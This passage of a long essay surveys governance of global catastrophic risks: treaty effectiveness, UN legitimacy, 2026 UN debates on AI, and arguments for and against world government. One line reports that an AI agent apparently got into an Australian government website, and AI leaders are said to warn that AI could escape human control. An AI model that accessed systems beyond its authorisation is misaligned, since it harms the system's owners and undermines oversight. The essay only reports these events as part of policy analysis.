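No later proposal for controlling a dangerous technology has gone as far as the Baruch Plan. Governments have instead built up treaties and agencies one danger at a time. For each of eight hazards, Rhodes and Kemp listed the treaties, international organisations, expert networks and private groups involved, and noted what these covered and what they left out. The table summarises their findings for seven of the hazards as of 2019. They found no well-established arrangements for the eighth, unknown risks.

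| Danger | Main arrangements | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties, IAEA inspections, a network for detecting tests | Disarmament by the nuclear powers, plans for coping with the aftermath |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Bans on both kinds of weapon, rules on reporting outbreaks, disease surveillance | Inspections for germ weapons, national capacity to contain outbreaks |
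| Climate change | UN climate convention, Paris Agreement, scientific panel | Plans for tipping points and extreme warming |
| Asteroid impact | Good tracking and early warning | Preparing for an impact |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Networks of scientists and observatories | A responsible organisation, a standard alert system |
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth) | A non-binding moratorium | Binding rules on research and use |
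| Catastrophic uses of AI | Voluntary principles, expert groups | Direct regulation under international law |

Governments' efforts don't match the dangers very well. Rhodes and Kemp cite estimates that a super-volcano erupts about once every 17,000 years, while a globally catastrophic asteroid strikes about once every several hundred thousand years. Yet the arrangements for dealing with asteroids are considerably better. The UN's disaster office focuses on natural disasters too small to count as global catastrophes, and climate agreements focus on average warming rather than the worst cases.

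Consent explains some of this pattern. Asteroid tracking works well partly because no government gains from an impact, so space agencies have little reason to hide their data. The moratorium on geoengineering comes from the Convention on Biological Diversity, which does not include the United States, one of the countries most able to cool the planet on its own.

Rhodes and Kemp described their survey as representative rather than exhaustive. Its AI row is out of date because the UN has since created a scientific panel and a forum for governments. This kind of survey is also much more useful for finding missing treaties than for measuring whether existing ones work.

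### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to measure whether treaties work as intended by pooling earlier research in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, described the method in an article for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties.

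They pooled the results of 82 of these in a meta-analysis. In the published abstract they call these the higher-quality studies. Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, an interview with one of the team, explains instead that only about 82 had reported their results in enough detail. These descriptions are not quite the same, since a poor study can be reported in detail.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on other subjects, such as the environment and human rights, the team found that only one design choice might improve results: including a way to enforce the rules. Trade agreements are unusually easy to enforce, because a country that breaks one can lose access to its partner's market. A government that secretly breeds a germ weapon faces no penalty until someone catches it and other governments agree on one.

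This evidence counts against the UN, but it doesn't show that treaties against catastrophe are useless. There are more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers can evaluate only those whose effects they can measure. If a treaty had prevented a nuclear war, that war would not appear in the data. Averages also hide successes. Rhodes and Kemp judge that the Montreal Protocol and its parent convention govern ozone-destroying chemicals effectively, though they find most other environmental agreements weak.

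### One vote each and five vetoes

The UN's best claim to legitimacy is that nearly every country is a member. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead on AI because it is the only body that represents the whole world, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. He said that 111 of the countries at its first meeting on AI governance that July had never taken part in any discussion of AI, a claim that a group of rich countries would have had trouble making.

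However, a state can belong to the UN without its people's consent. Tuvalu and India each have one vote in the General Assembly, although India has more than 100,000 times as many people. Many voting governments have never faced a fair election. Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires the continuing consent of democratic states, because a dictatorship's agreement is little evidence that its people accept the rules.

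The veto is harder to defend. *AI on the Agenda*, a commentary by the American research institute Stimson Center on a 2025 Security Council debate, complains that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. No principle justifies giving a veto to Britain and France but not to India, Brazil or any African country.

The veto does have a safety function. Without it, nine members could order the others to use force against a nuclear power, which might start a catastrophe. The veto also gives the strongest states a reason to stay. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which made the League much less useful. But the UN can't coerce the states with the most dangerous weapons, so it can only prevent a Type-2a catastrophe, in which powerful states do the damage, by persuading those states.

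The veto rules out neutrality in the Security Council, where governments openly pursue their interests. The agencies are more likely to be neutral, since their inspectors are supposed to work for the organisation rather than any government. The OPCW is a good test because powers on opposing sides have accused it of wrongdoing.

In 2002 the United States organised a vote to remove the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani believed he was removed for trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent in inspectors and weakened the case for an invasion. The following year an international labour tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful, but by then he had been replaced.

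In 2019, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma. In 2023, they attributed the attack to the Syrian air force. Syria and its ally Russia called the investigation biased, and leaked documents showed that two former inspectors disputed the 2019 findings. The OPCW rejected the inspectors' criticisms and stood by its conclusion.

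An agency that both sides accuse of bias is not necessarily neutral, since both could be right. In these cases, though, the leadership seems more vulnerable than the inspections. The OPCW could not protect its director from the United States, although it was able to reach a conclusion that angered Russia.

The IAEA had a similar problem in 2026, when its director, Rafael Grossi, ran for Secretary-General. He was responsible for inspecting states for nuclear weapons while seeking votes from governments with strong opinions about those inspections. This was a conflict of interest even if he never did anyone a favour. Another candidate, Ivonne Baki, proposed limiting the Secretary-General to one five-year term. According to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*, she argued that someone who didn't need re-election could take tougher decisions.

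### Promises to future generations

The UN has lasted for more than 80 years, longer than any government that funds it has held office, but it has struggled to give future people formal representation. At the Rio+20 conference in 2012, supporters tried and failed to create an ombudsman for future generations, who would have worked under the Secretary-General. Rhodes and Kemp mention only one other attempt, a non-binding report by the Secretary-General in 2013.

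In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging agreement on reforming international cooperation, with a Declaration on Future Generations attached. In the Declaration, governments promise to consider the interests of future people when they make policy. All these governments accepted the principle, which was a real advance. But neither text is a treaty, and no court or agency can overrule a government that neglects its promise.

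Even this much consent was difficult to get. Just before the Assembly adopted the Pact, Russia proposed an amendment stating that the UN should not intervene in matters within a country's domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted not to consider it. The disagreement was substantive, because most catastrophic risks involve domestic matters, such as the research in a country's laboratories.

A promise to future generations is easy to make because the people who would object if it were broken have not been born. The Declaration would be more useful if it appointed someone to object on their behalf. Even an ombudsman with no power to block anything could publish an annual list of neglected dangers, which governments would have to answer or be seen to ignore.

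### The scientific panel on AI

The UN has been more active in assessing AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity rather than as government delegates. They come from different regions, and the Assembly limited how many could share a nationality or an employer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a co-chair.

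The panel's job is to assess existing research for governments without telling them what to do. One of its 2026 issue briefs covered testing AI models in local languages. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* quotes a panel member, Vukosi Marivate, saying that models perform worse in many languages, including African ones and Caribbean Creoles, and may be less safe in them. A panel with members from around the world is well placed to notice this problem, which a company in California could easily miss.

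It is much less able to judge whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, because it has no right to test the model and no large permanent staff to check the developers' results.

Even with better access, the panel would face what the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate review, calls the "evidence dilemma". This is Collingridge's dilemma of control on a shorter timescale. Rules based on early evidence may prove useless or harmful, but AI can change a good deal between annual reports.

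The panel could at least say in advance which test results should lead to an independent review and which should stop a release. But its mandate is to inform rather than prescribe, and governments that dislike regulation would probably object. Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He may well be right, but his personal warnings make it easier for opponents to dismiss the panel as partisan.

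### The United States refuses

The panel was meant to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, says the meeting covers AI safety, the needs of developing countries and ways to make national rules compatible. The first meeting opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that Guterres used the occasion to call for a global system of governance.

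The American government had already ruled this out. In February its science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). But in June a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

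The disagreement reached the Security Council on 23 September. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, warned the Council that AI could escape human control. Amodei asked governments to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons and to agree on common tests for new models. He also wanted better ways to verify what models can do and an international system for reporting serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

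Kratsios replied that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* summarises this as a rejection of any international oversight, which is broader than what he said. He was willing for governments to share good practice. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, sided with the companies and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. China called for more cooperation across borders. The session ended without an international agreement (RMF24, *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*).

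One of Kratsios's two arguments was about legitimacy. He said Americans' elected representatives would make laws for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people. This principle is reasonable only for risks that stay within one country. The Indian Express reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* that, on the day of the session, Australia's prime minister said an AI agent developed by OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June. Australians do not vote for Congress, and an Australian law would not have covered how an American company trained its agent.

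He also argued that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. Few governments could evaluate an advanced model today. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites UN figures of about 500 incident response teams in rich countries and six in low-income countries. But this is a better argument for building up the UN's expertise than for leaving the task to governments that have even less.

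The American refusal matters more than most because so much of the world's advanced AI comes from the United States. China is the only other country with comparable influence, and the two prefer to deal with each other directly. Reuters reported that, before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the day after the session, their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. Such a system could be very useful in a crisis, but the other 191 UN members would depend on what the two governments chose to tell them.

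### A framework within a year

Guterres tried again in Barbados on 23 November, when he asked governments to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The formal call from the summit was weaker. It was only for member states to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

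The framework would include shared approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres wanted compatible national systems rather than one set of global rules. He may have been trying to meet the American objection, but Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres had also proposed a fund of about three billion dollars to help poorer countries, but the summit's declaration named no donors.

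The Secretary-General was due to leave office on 31 December and promised to recommend AI to his successor as a priority, but in early December there was still no successor. The Security Council has to recommend a candidate to the General Assembly, which has never rejected one, and any permanent member can block a candidate. In the Council's tenth informal poll, on 30 November, the leading candidate, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, received 11 votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members, according to Infokava. Every other candidate also had at least one permanent member against them.

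The Charter has no procedure for when a Secretary-General's term ends without a successor. A former UN official quoted in Fakti.bg's *The UN Still Has No Successor to Guterres* (2026) expected the Council and the Assembly to keep working, but with difficulties over senior appointments and the budget. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports that some diplomats thought one of Guterres's deputies might act as caretaker. A caretaker seems unlikely to use Article 99 to raise a danger that a permanent member wanted to keep off the agenda. Even a Secretary-General with a full term may be reluctant to do so, because any of the five permanent members can veto the appointment.

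### What a slow forum can still do

Defenders of the UN can accept all of this and reply that coercion was never its main purpose. A forum where everyone meets can establish shared facts and gradually make some behaviour unacceptable. Hoffman and colleagues give this defence some support, because they found that effective treaties worked more through socialisation and norms than through long-term legal processes.

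Some treaties are encouraging examples. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the ban now applies even to states that never joined. After the United States tried to use weather as a weapon in Vietnam, governments agreed in 1976 to prohibit hostile changes to the environment. American research on modifying the weather had fallen sharply by 1979, and Rhodes and Kemp think the treaty helped. But weather weapons had never worked very well, so governments gave up little by banning them.

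Norms are much weaker when a forbidden weapon seems valuable and is easy to hide. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Shared facts also have a limited effect on what governments do. The UN's climate panel has given governments an agreed account of the science since 1990, but when Rhodes and Kemp wrote, median projections were still roughly 2.6 to 3.5 degrees of warming by 2100. Governments mostly accepted the facts but disagreed about who should pay.

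Slow negotiation is itself a problem. In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp reported that talks on autonomous weapons had produced no rules and that the great powers showed little interest. Shortly before the Barbados summit, negotiators extended the talks to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung. Norms that take decades to form may be adequate for asteroids, but they offer little protection against a technology that changes every few months.

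The UN's work on AI could have more effect if willing governments attached it to trade, the one area where Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties reliably succeed. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted to make the power to cut off an AI model in an emergency a condition of buying it. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept a set of security principles before entering a market. A common UN test would give small countries a standard to demand, and a company that wanted their business would have a reason to meet it even if its own government had rejected global rules. Barbados is too small a market to change much alone, so this would depend on large buyers such as the European Union joining in. It would not affect a model that a government built for its own army and did not try to sell.

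## World government as a remedy and as a danger

The United Nations can do little if a government builds a dangerous technology for its own army and refuses to discuss it. A world government could stop the project, because its laws would bind every state and it would have the power to enforce them. Supporters see this as the only complete protection against global catastrophe. Opponents fear that a world government could itself become the catastrophe, with nobody left outside to overthrow it.

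### The argument from danger

The case for a world government has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If technology keeps developing, some of it will devastate civilisation unless the present world order changes.
2. Treaties among sovereign states cannot reliably prevent this.
3. An authority able to bind every state could prevent it.
4. There is therefore a strong reason to create such an authority.

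Soon after Hiroshima, Albert Einstein proposed in the *Atlantic Monthly* (November 1945) that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain found a world government and commit their military forces to it. He feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) lists Bertrand Russell, Albert Camus and Jawaharlal Nehru among the idea's other postwar advocates.

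The world federalists, a movement with tens of thousands of American members by the late 1940s, wanted a global version of the American federation. They argued that a treaty binds a state only while its government chooses to keep it, and that sanctions and war are the only ways to punish a whole state. Federal law applies to individuals, so a world court could try the general who ordered a secret bomb without anyone having to attack his country.

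Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, worked out the details in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), which rewrote the UN Charter article by article. Under their plan, every country would disarm in stages until it had only police, while a standing world force grew to replace the national armies. By then the Cold War had largely ended the world government movement's political influence.

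The federalists worried about states. Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the modern version of the first premise, also covers individuals, so his remedy adds extremely effective policing to strong global governance.

He offers the hypothesis as one reason for such powers, but does not say whether the world should create them. He says that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and that he has left out most of the opposing arguments because they are well known. The hypothesis supports a power to suppress acts that almost everyone opposes and to settle disputes that would otherwise devastate civilisation, but not global control of other matters, such as education.

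### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the first premise in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, aircraft or computer hacking allow ever smaller groups to do ever more damage, as many people in the technology industry believe. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by their theoretical lethality per dollar and found that nuclear bombs and AK-47 rifles were about equal. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

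Hanson also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. That looks doubtful, because in 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner deliberately crashed it and killed the other 149 people on board, though an arsonist in an ancient wooden city might have killed as many.

The lack of a trend is a good reason to distrust anyone who says the danger is already rising. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because one sufficiently bad invention would be enough to make it true. The heaviest conventional bombs of the Second World War weighed about ten tonnes, while the Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Nobody could have predicted that jump from a chart of bomb sizes up to 1944.

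Hanson's other complaint, that extreme scenarios may make bad policy, is harder to answer. He thinks the problem resembles the one lawyers describe when they say that bad cases make bad law. Somebody can match any scenario in which too little government kills everyone with one in which too much government does, and nobody has a good method for weighing the two. He adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the policy response to fears about nanotechnology.

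### Would anything less be enough?

Bostrom's evidence for the second premise is the Cold War. Both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them. They could have cut the risk substantially by scrapping most of their weapons, and the world would have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Instead, the stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986, and decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

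The law professor Ilya Somin, in an essay for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, replies that a few large powers can solve most global problems by agreement. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most greenhouse gas emissions. Each knows it is so big that the agreement would collapse if it cheated, so none can expect to benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. Somin accepts that governments may disagree about whether a danger is real, but points out that factions inside a world government would disagree too. He adds that if the proposed action is a mistake, it's good that somebody can block it.

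This reply is sound when the harm depends on the total, as with emissions, because small countries that refuse to join make little difference. It fails when one country's lapse could cause the catastrophe. Suppose that a germ that killed billions could come from any country that failed to control its laboratories, and that each of the 193 UN members had an independent 99 per cent chance of enforcing a ban properly. The chance that all would do so is 0.99<sup>193</sup>, or about 14 per cent. Agreement among the large powers also does little good when the danger is a war between them.

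Another alternative is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which Bostrom calls "differential technological development". Governments could fund outbreak monitoring and air filtration while discouraging cheaper ways to enrich uranium. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines to make it. *Apocalypse Next*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, similarly favours innovation and decentralised decisions over "global government".

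Bostrom suggests starting with such measures, but warns that they cover only some dangers and may work only for a time. An attacker can use a new germ as soon as it exists, before anyone has made and distributed a vaccine. There may be no defence against some technologies.

However, he defines a vulnerability as a technology that devastates civilisation by default, which means that ordinary defences have already failed. The need for something extraordinary follows almost automatically from this definition. The disagreement is about whether such a technology exists. For the dangers people can already name, better-monitored laboratories and stronger treaties look like a much safer choice than a world government. The case for going further depends mostly on dangers that nobody has identified yet.

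### Can a government create a community?

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr attacked the third premise in a 1949 essay, *The Illusion of World Government*. He argued that people obey a government mainly because they already belong to a community. Police can deal with a few lawbreakers but cannot hold together a population that doesn't want to live under the same law, so a world constitution would fail in the cases that mattered. Federalists liked to cite the American Constitution of 1787, but the Americans who wrote it had already fought a war together, as Niebuhr pointed out, and their union still had a civil war within a lifetime.

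Governments sometimes create communities. In the nineteenth century many French villagers did not speak French, and schools, railways and conscription helped turn them into a nation. But this took generations and much coercion, and the French state already controlled the territory. Crawford (2019), in *Widening Perspectives*, would start with the community instead, because he thinks space exploration and histories that begin with the origin of the universe could give people a common human identity on which to build a federal world government. That may be possible, but nobody knows how to produce such an identity by a given date.

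Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argues more ambitiously that conflict creates the community. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In his account, people and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and they fight when denied this. Because no authority stands above states, they also keep improving their weapons, so war becomes steadily more destructive. Eventually, it becomes too dangerous for states to deny one another recognition.

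Wendt expects this process to pass through five stages, with each new stage fixing a problem that made the previous one unstable. In a system of states, governments do not accept one another's right to exist. In a society of states they do, but war is still a legitimate way to settle disputes. In a world society they give up war, but none is obliged to defend a victim of aggression. Under collective security they defend one another, but any of them can still back out. In a world state they no longer can.

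Earlier philosophers had used similar reasoning but stopped short of a world state. Immanuel Kant expected conflict to produce peaceful republics that kept their sovereignty, and G. W. F. Hegel thought the struggle for recognition would unite individuals into states but would not unite the states. Wendt replies that neither foresaw how destructive weapons would become.

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) calls Wendt perhaps the most influential American theorist of international relations, so his argument helped make the subject respectable again. But the argument offers little reassurance about catastrophe, because he guessed that a world state would take 100 to 200 years to form. He also compares the process to the growth of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. A nuclear war would be such an interruption, and the increasingly destructive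 weapons that are supposed to drive states together could kill their populations first.

### Watching eight billion people

Even a world government would have to find the individuals who wanted to destroy the world. Bostrom describes what this might involve in a thought experiment with a deliberately Orwellian name, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station looks at the video and can question the wearer, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, hides names and faces until they are needed for an investigation, and monitors the officers for abuse.

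He says that if the cost fell to about 140 dollars a person per year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of world output. When he published the figure in 2019, world output was around 11,400 dollars a person at market exchange rates, so the share would have been about 1.2 per cent. With today's population of roughly 8.3 billion and world output of about 120 trillion dollars, the system would cost 1.16 trillion dollars a year, just under 1 per cent of output. The 140 dollars is an assumption about future prices, but even at twice that cost the system would take less money than the world spends on its armed forces.

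Reliability is a bigger problem than cost for a system meant to stop mass murderers. If one person in a million would commit mass murder, there are about 8,300 such people worldwide, and a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss about eight. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, those eight might ruin eight cities, which civilisation could survive. The same system would be inadequate if one person could release a germ that killed billions.

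The pressure to imprison people on suspicion would therefore be enormous. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,300 plotters, that would mean 830,000 innocent prisoners.

Because a warning might come too late to start building such a system, Bostrom suggests creating it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression that somebody could simply switch on. To make it safer, designers could require several independent parties to approve any use and show each official only the information they needed. A careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the danger of tyranny if it replaced a reckless one begun in a panic, but every government that wanted such a system would claim that its own project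 was careful.

### A tyranny with no outside

Kant warned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He expected a single world state to become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy. Ghassim and Pauli caution that his views on a world republic were more complex and more favorable than people who quote this phrase tend to suggest. Modern critics fear a worse outcome, in which a global despotism lasts.

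The economist Bryan Caplan examined this danger in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a summary on Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last long. Mass killing in the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

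Part of Caplan's explanation is that these regimes had rivals. Somin, who makes the same argument, says rivals can overthrow a regime by force, as the Allies did in Germany, or weaken it by example, as when the West's prosperity and freedom helped discredit communism in Eastern Europe. A totalitarian world state would face neither threat. Somin also reports Caplan's point that technology could remove the internal threats. Rulers might extend their lives, screen possible successors for loyalty and use surveillance to catch plotters early. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can change from within.

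History only partly supports this argument. Stalin and Mao died of natural causes, and their successors relaxed the terror themselves. A world dictator would presumably die too, unless medicine could greatly extend life. But North Korea has lasted since 1948 beside South Korea, one of the most successful democracies in Asia, so outside examples are evidently not enough to end a regime that can hide them from its people. They can still help reformers, however. Deng could look at Japan and Singapore when he wanted better policies, while a reformer inside a world state would have no other countries to learn from.

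Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. In a post on Econlib (2008), he said that this involved a good deal of guesswork. His overall estimate covers futures with and without a move towards world government. He argued that people who turn to world government for protection against other catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for a totalitarian one.

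Somin's most distinctive argument is that people would have nowhere to go to escape a bad world government. Millions have escaped bad national governments by moving, and he believes that people exercise more real choice when they "vote with their feet" than when they vote in elections. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most voters reasonably learn very little about politics, while someone deciding where to live has far more reason to become informed. A liberal world government might open every internal border, which would be a huge gain in freedom, but many governments have restricted movement within their own territory.

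He adds that if a world government had the only nuclear weapons, nobody could deter it from using them. It might destroy one rebellious city as a warning to the others. This objection applies directly to Bostrom's suggestion that a global authority could keep a nuclear arsenal to defeat any state that tried to break out.

A small annual risk of dictatorship adds up to a large risk over a century. Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance that it becomes one within a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 per cent. Somin gives this figure as 37 per cent, which is roughly the chance that it stays democratic. To keep the risk over a century below 1 per cent, the annual risk would have to be about one in 10,000.

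Suppose that a world government cut the chance of some other global catastrophe this century from 10 per cent to 5. If it also brought a 63 per cent chance of dictatorship, it would be worth having only if the dictatorship were less than about a twelfth as bad as the catastrophe. With a 1 per cent chance of dictatorship, it would be worth having unless the dictatorship were more than five times as bad. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for a world government depends heavily on the annual risk of dictatorship, and there has never been a world government from which to estimate that risk. Somin himself guesses that if a world government existed, the chance of global *totalitarianism* within the next century or two would be far below 50 per cent.

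Bostrom accepts the danger, calling a world government a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, political progress might end, because the regime would never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

### Honest mistakes on a world scale

A world government could do terrible harm even without a tyrant in charge. Turchin observes that large institutions often predict poorly and therefore tend to use too much force. An authority that recognises a danger early can respond gently, perhaps by refusing one laboratory a licence. If it recognises the danger only when a catastrophe is near, it may have to close every laboratory and arrest the staff.

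Turchin's wider classification divides responses to global catastrophe into four plans and a category of "bad plans", which would cause a catastrophe. Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe, Plan B is to survive it in refuges, and Plan C is to leave records for whoever comes next. Plan D covers unlikely remedies, such as asking aliens for help. He places a peaceful "super United Nations" in Plan A, although he worries that nobody could control the resulting government. A totalitarian world government that emerged from a world war may belong among the bad plans, because it could not correct itself and would make catastrophic mistakes.

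China's Great Leap Forward shows how such a mistake can happen. From 1958, Mao's government forced farmers into communes and imposed useless methods of growing crops and making steel. Local officials were afraid to report failure, so they invented record harvests, and the state took grain that the villages needed to survive. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 55 million, out of a population of around 650 million. The same share of today's world population would be 190 million to 700 million people, and the upper figure is close to the threshold for a global catastrophe.

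The famine under Mao stayed within China because he governed only China. In 1961 China began buying wheat from Canada and Australia, where farmers had not been subject to his policies. If a world government had imposed the same policies everywhere, there would have been no unaffected country to buy wheat from.

A world government could also make false alarms about technology harder to correct. If one country bans a safe medicine, people can see that patients elsewhere are taking it without harm, but a worldwide ban would prevent that evidence from appearing.

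### Can a constitution contain it?

Supporters usually reply that they want a federation with limited powers. Crawford, for example, favours "subsidiarity", the principle that the lowest level of government that can handle a problem should do so. Under this principle, towns would run their schools and the world government would deal with nuclear weapons.

Somin is only moderately optimistic about this, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, especially in crises. A world government created to prevent catastrophes would deal with crises constantly. If member states kept armies strong enough to resist it, it could not reliably stop them from building forbidden weapons. Without armies, they would have only courts and public opinion to defend their rights. These do protect people in many federations, but those federations also have free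 countries next to them, which a world government would not.

A narrower proposal is to limit the authority to a few named dangers. Ghassim and Pauli describe a plan by the political scientist Daniel Deudney for a union in which states restrain one another and manage only the gravest security threats. This would leave much less power for a tyrant to capture. But preventing one danger can require control over many other things. Einstein wanted his world government to control military matters and also to intervene wherever a minority oppressed a majority, since oppression can lead to war. That second power would have made it the judge of every country's politics. Similarly, if anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, an authority with power only over nuclear weapons would have to control glass, batteries and the teaching of physics.

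An expiry clause could make the powers lapse unless the member states voted to renew them. The Roman Republic set a similar limit on its dictators, who took command in an emergency for no more than six months. They gave up power on time for roughly three centuries. Then Sulla, who had won a civil war, took the office with no time limit, and Julius Caesar later held it for life. The rule had worked while other Romans could enforce it. In a world government, enforcement would likewise depend on who commanded the troops on the day the clause expired.

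Expiry would also be dangerous if it worked, because disarmed states would still know how to build a bomb. As the date approached, they would have to consider rearming, and each would want to start before its neighbours. The clause seems better suited to particular powers, such as a ban on one kind of experiment, than to the authority as a whole. If a world government had to justify each ban again every few years, it would at least find some that were based on false alarms.

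### Who wants a world government?

Scholars often assume that the public would never accept a world government. Ghassim and Pauli tested this assumption with online surveys of about 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2018 and 2021. The countries included China, India, Russia, the United States, Egypt, Kenya and Indonesia, and together had 54 per cent of the world's population.

The researchers randomly gave people different versions of the question. One group was asked only how far they supported or opposed a world government. Others read that it would be democratic, with people represented "through free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". Some read that it would have the right and the power to deal with global issues such as climate change, world poverty and international peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. In the 2021 surveys, some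 versions mentioned the coronavirus pandemic instead. People answered on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

| Type of world government | Support, each country counted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Focused on global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Focused on COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and focused on global issues | 69% | 72% |
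| Democratic and focused on COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

Support was generally higher in countries that were poorer, less free, less powerful or more populous. The United States was the only country where no version won a majority. An unusually high share of American respondents, 31 per cent, skipped the question.

These results are good evidence that most people are not put off by the idea of a world government, and that many care how it would be chosen. They are much weaker evidence that people would accept the kind of world government that catastrophe prevention requires. The questions did not mention giving up national armies, wearing a surveillance device or obeying a world parliament that had outvoted one's own country. The 69 per cent who supported a democratic world government focused on global issues also include 28 per cent of respondents who only "somewhat" supported it.

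A world government's right to rule would depend on what it did and on whether people could remove its leaders, but the surveys measure only whether people would believe it had that right. Bostrom notes that it would be further from ordinary people than a national government is, which may make it seem less legitimate and allow it to drift from the public interest. It would also have to include the United States, the country where the survey found the least support.

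### Fairness, patience and second opinions

A world government would not be neutral merely because it had no foreign rivals to favour or punish. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people, while the United States has about 4 per cent. If seats followed population, Americans would have to entrust their security to a body in which others could always outvote them, as the Soviet Union would have had to under the Baruch Plan. India would do worse with one seat per country. Clark and Sohn compromised by giving larger countries more seats up to a limit, which is fairer than a veto but still leaves permanent minorities.

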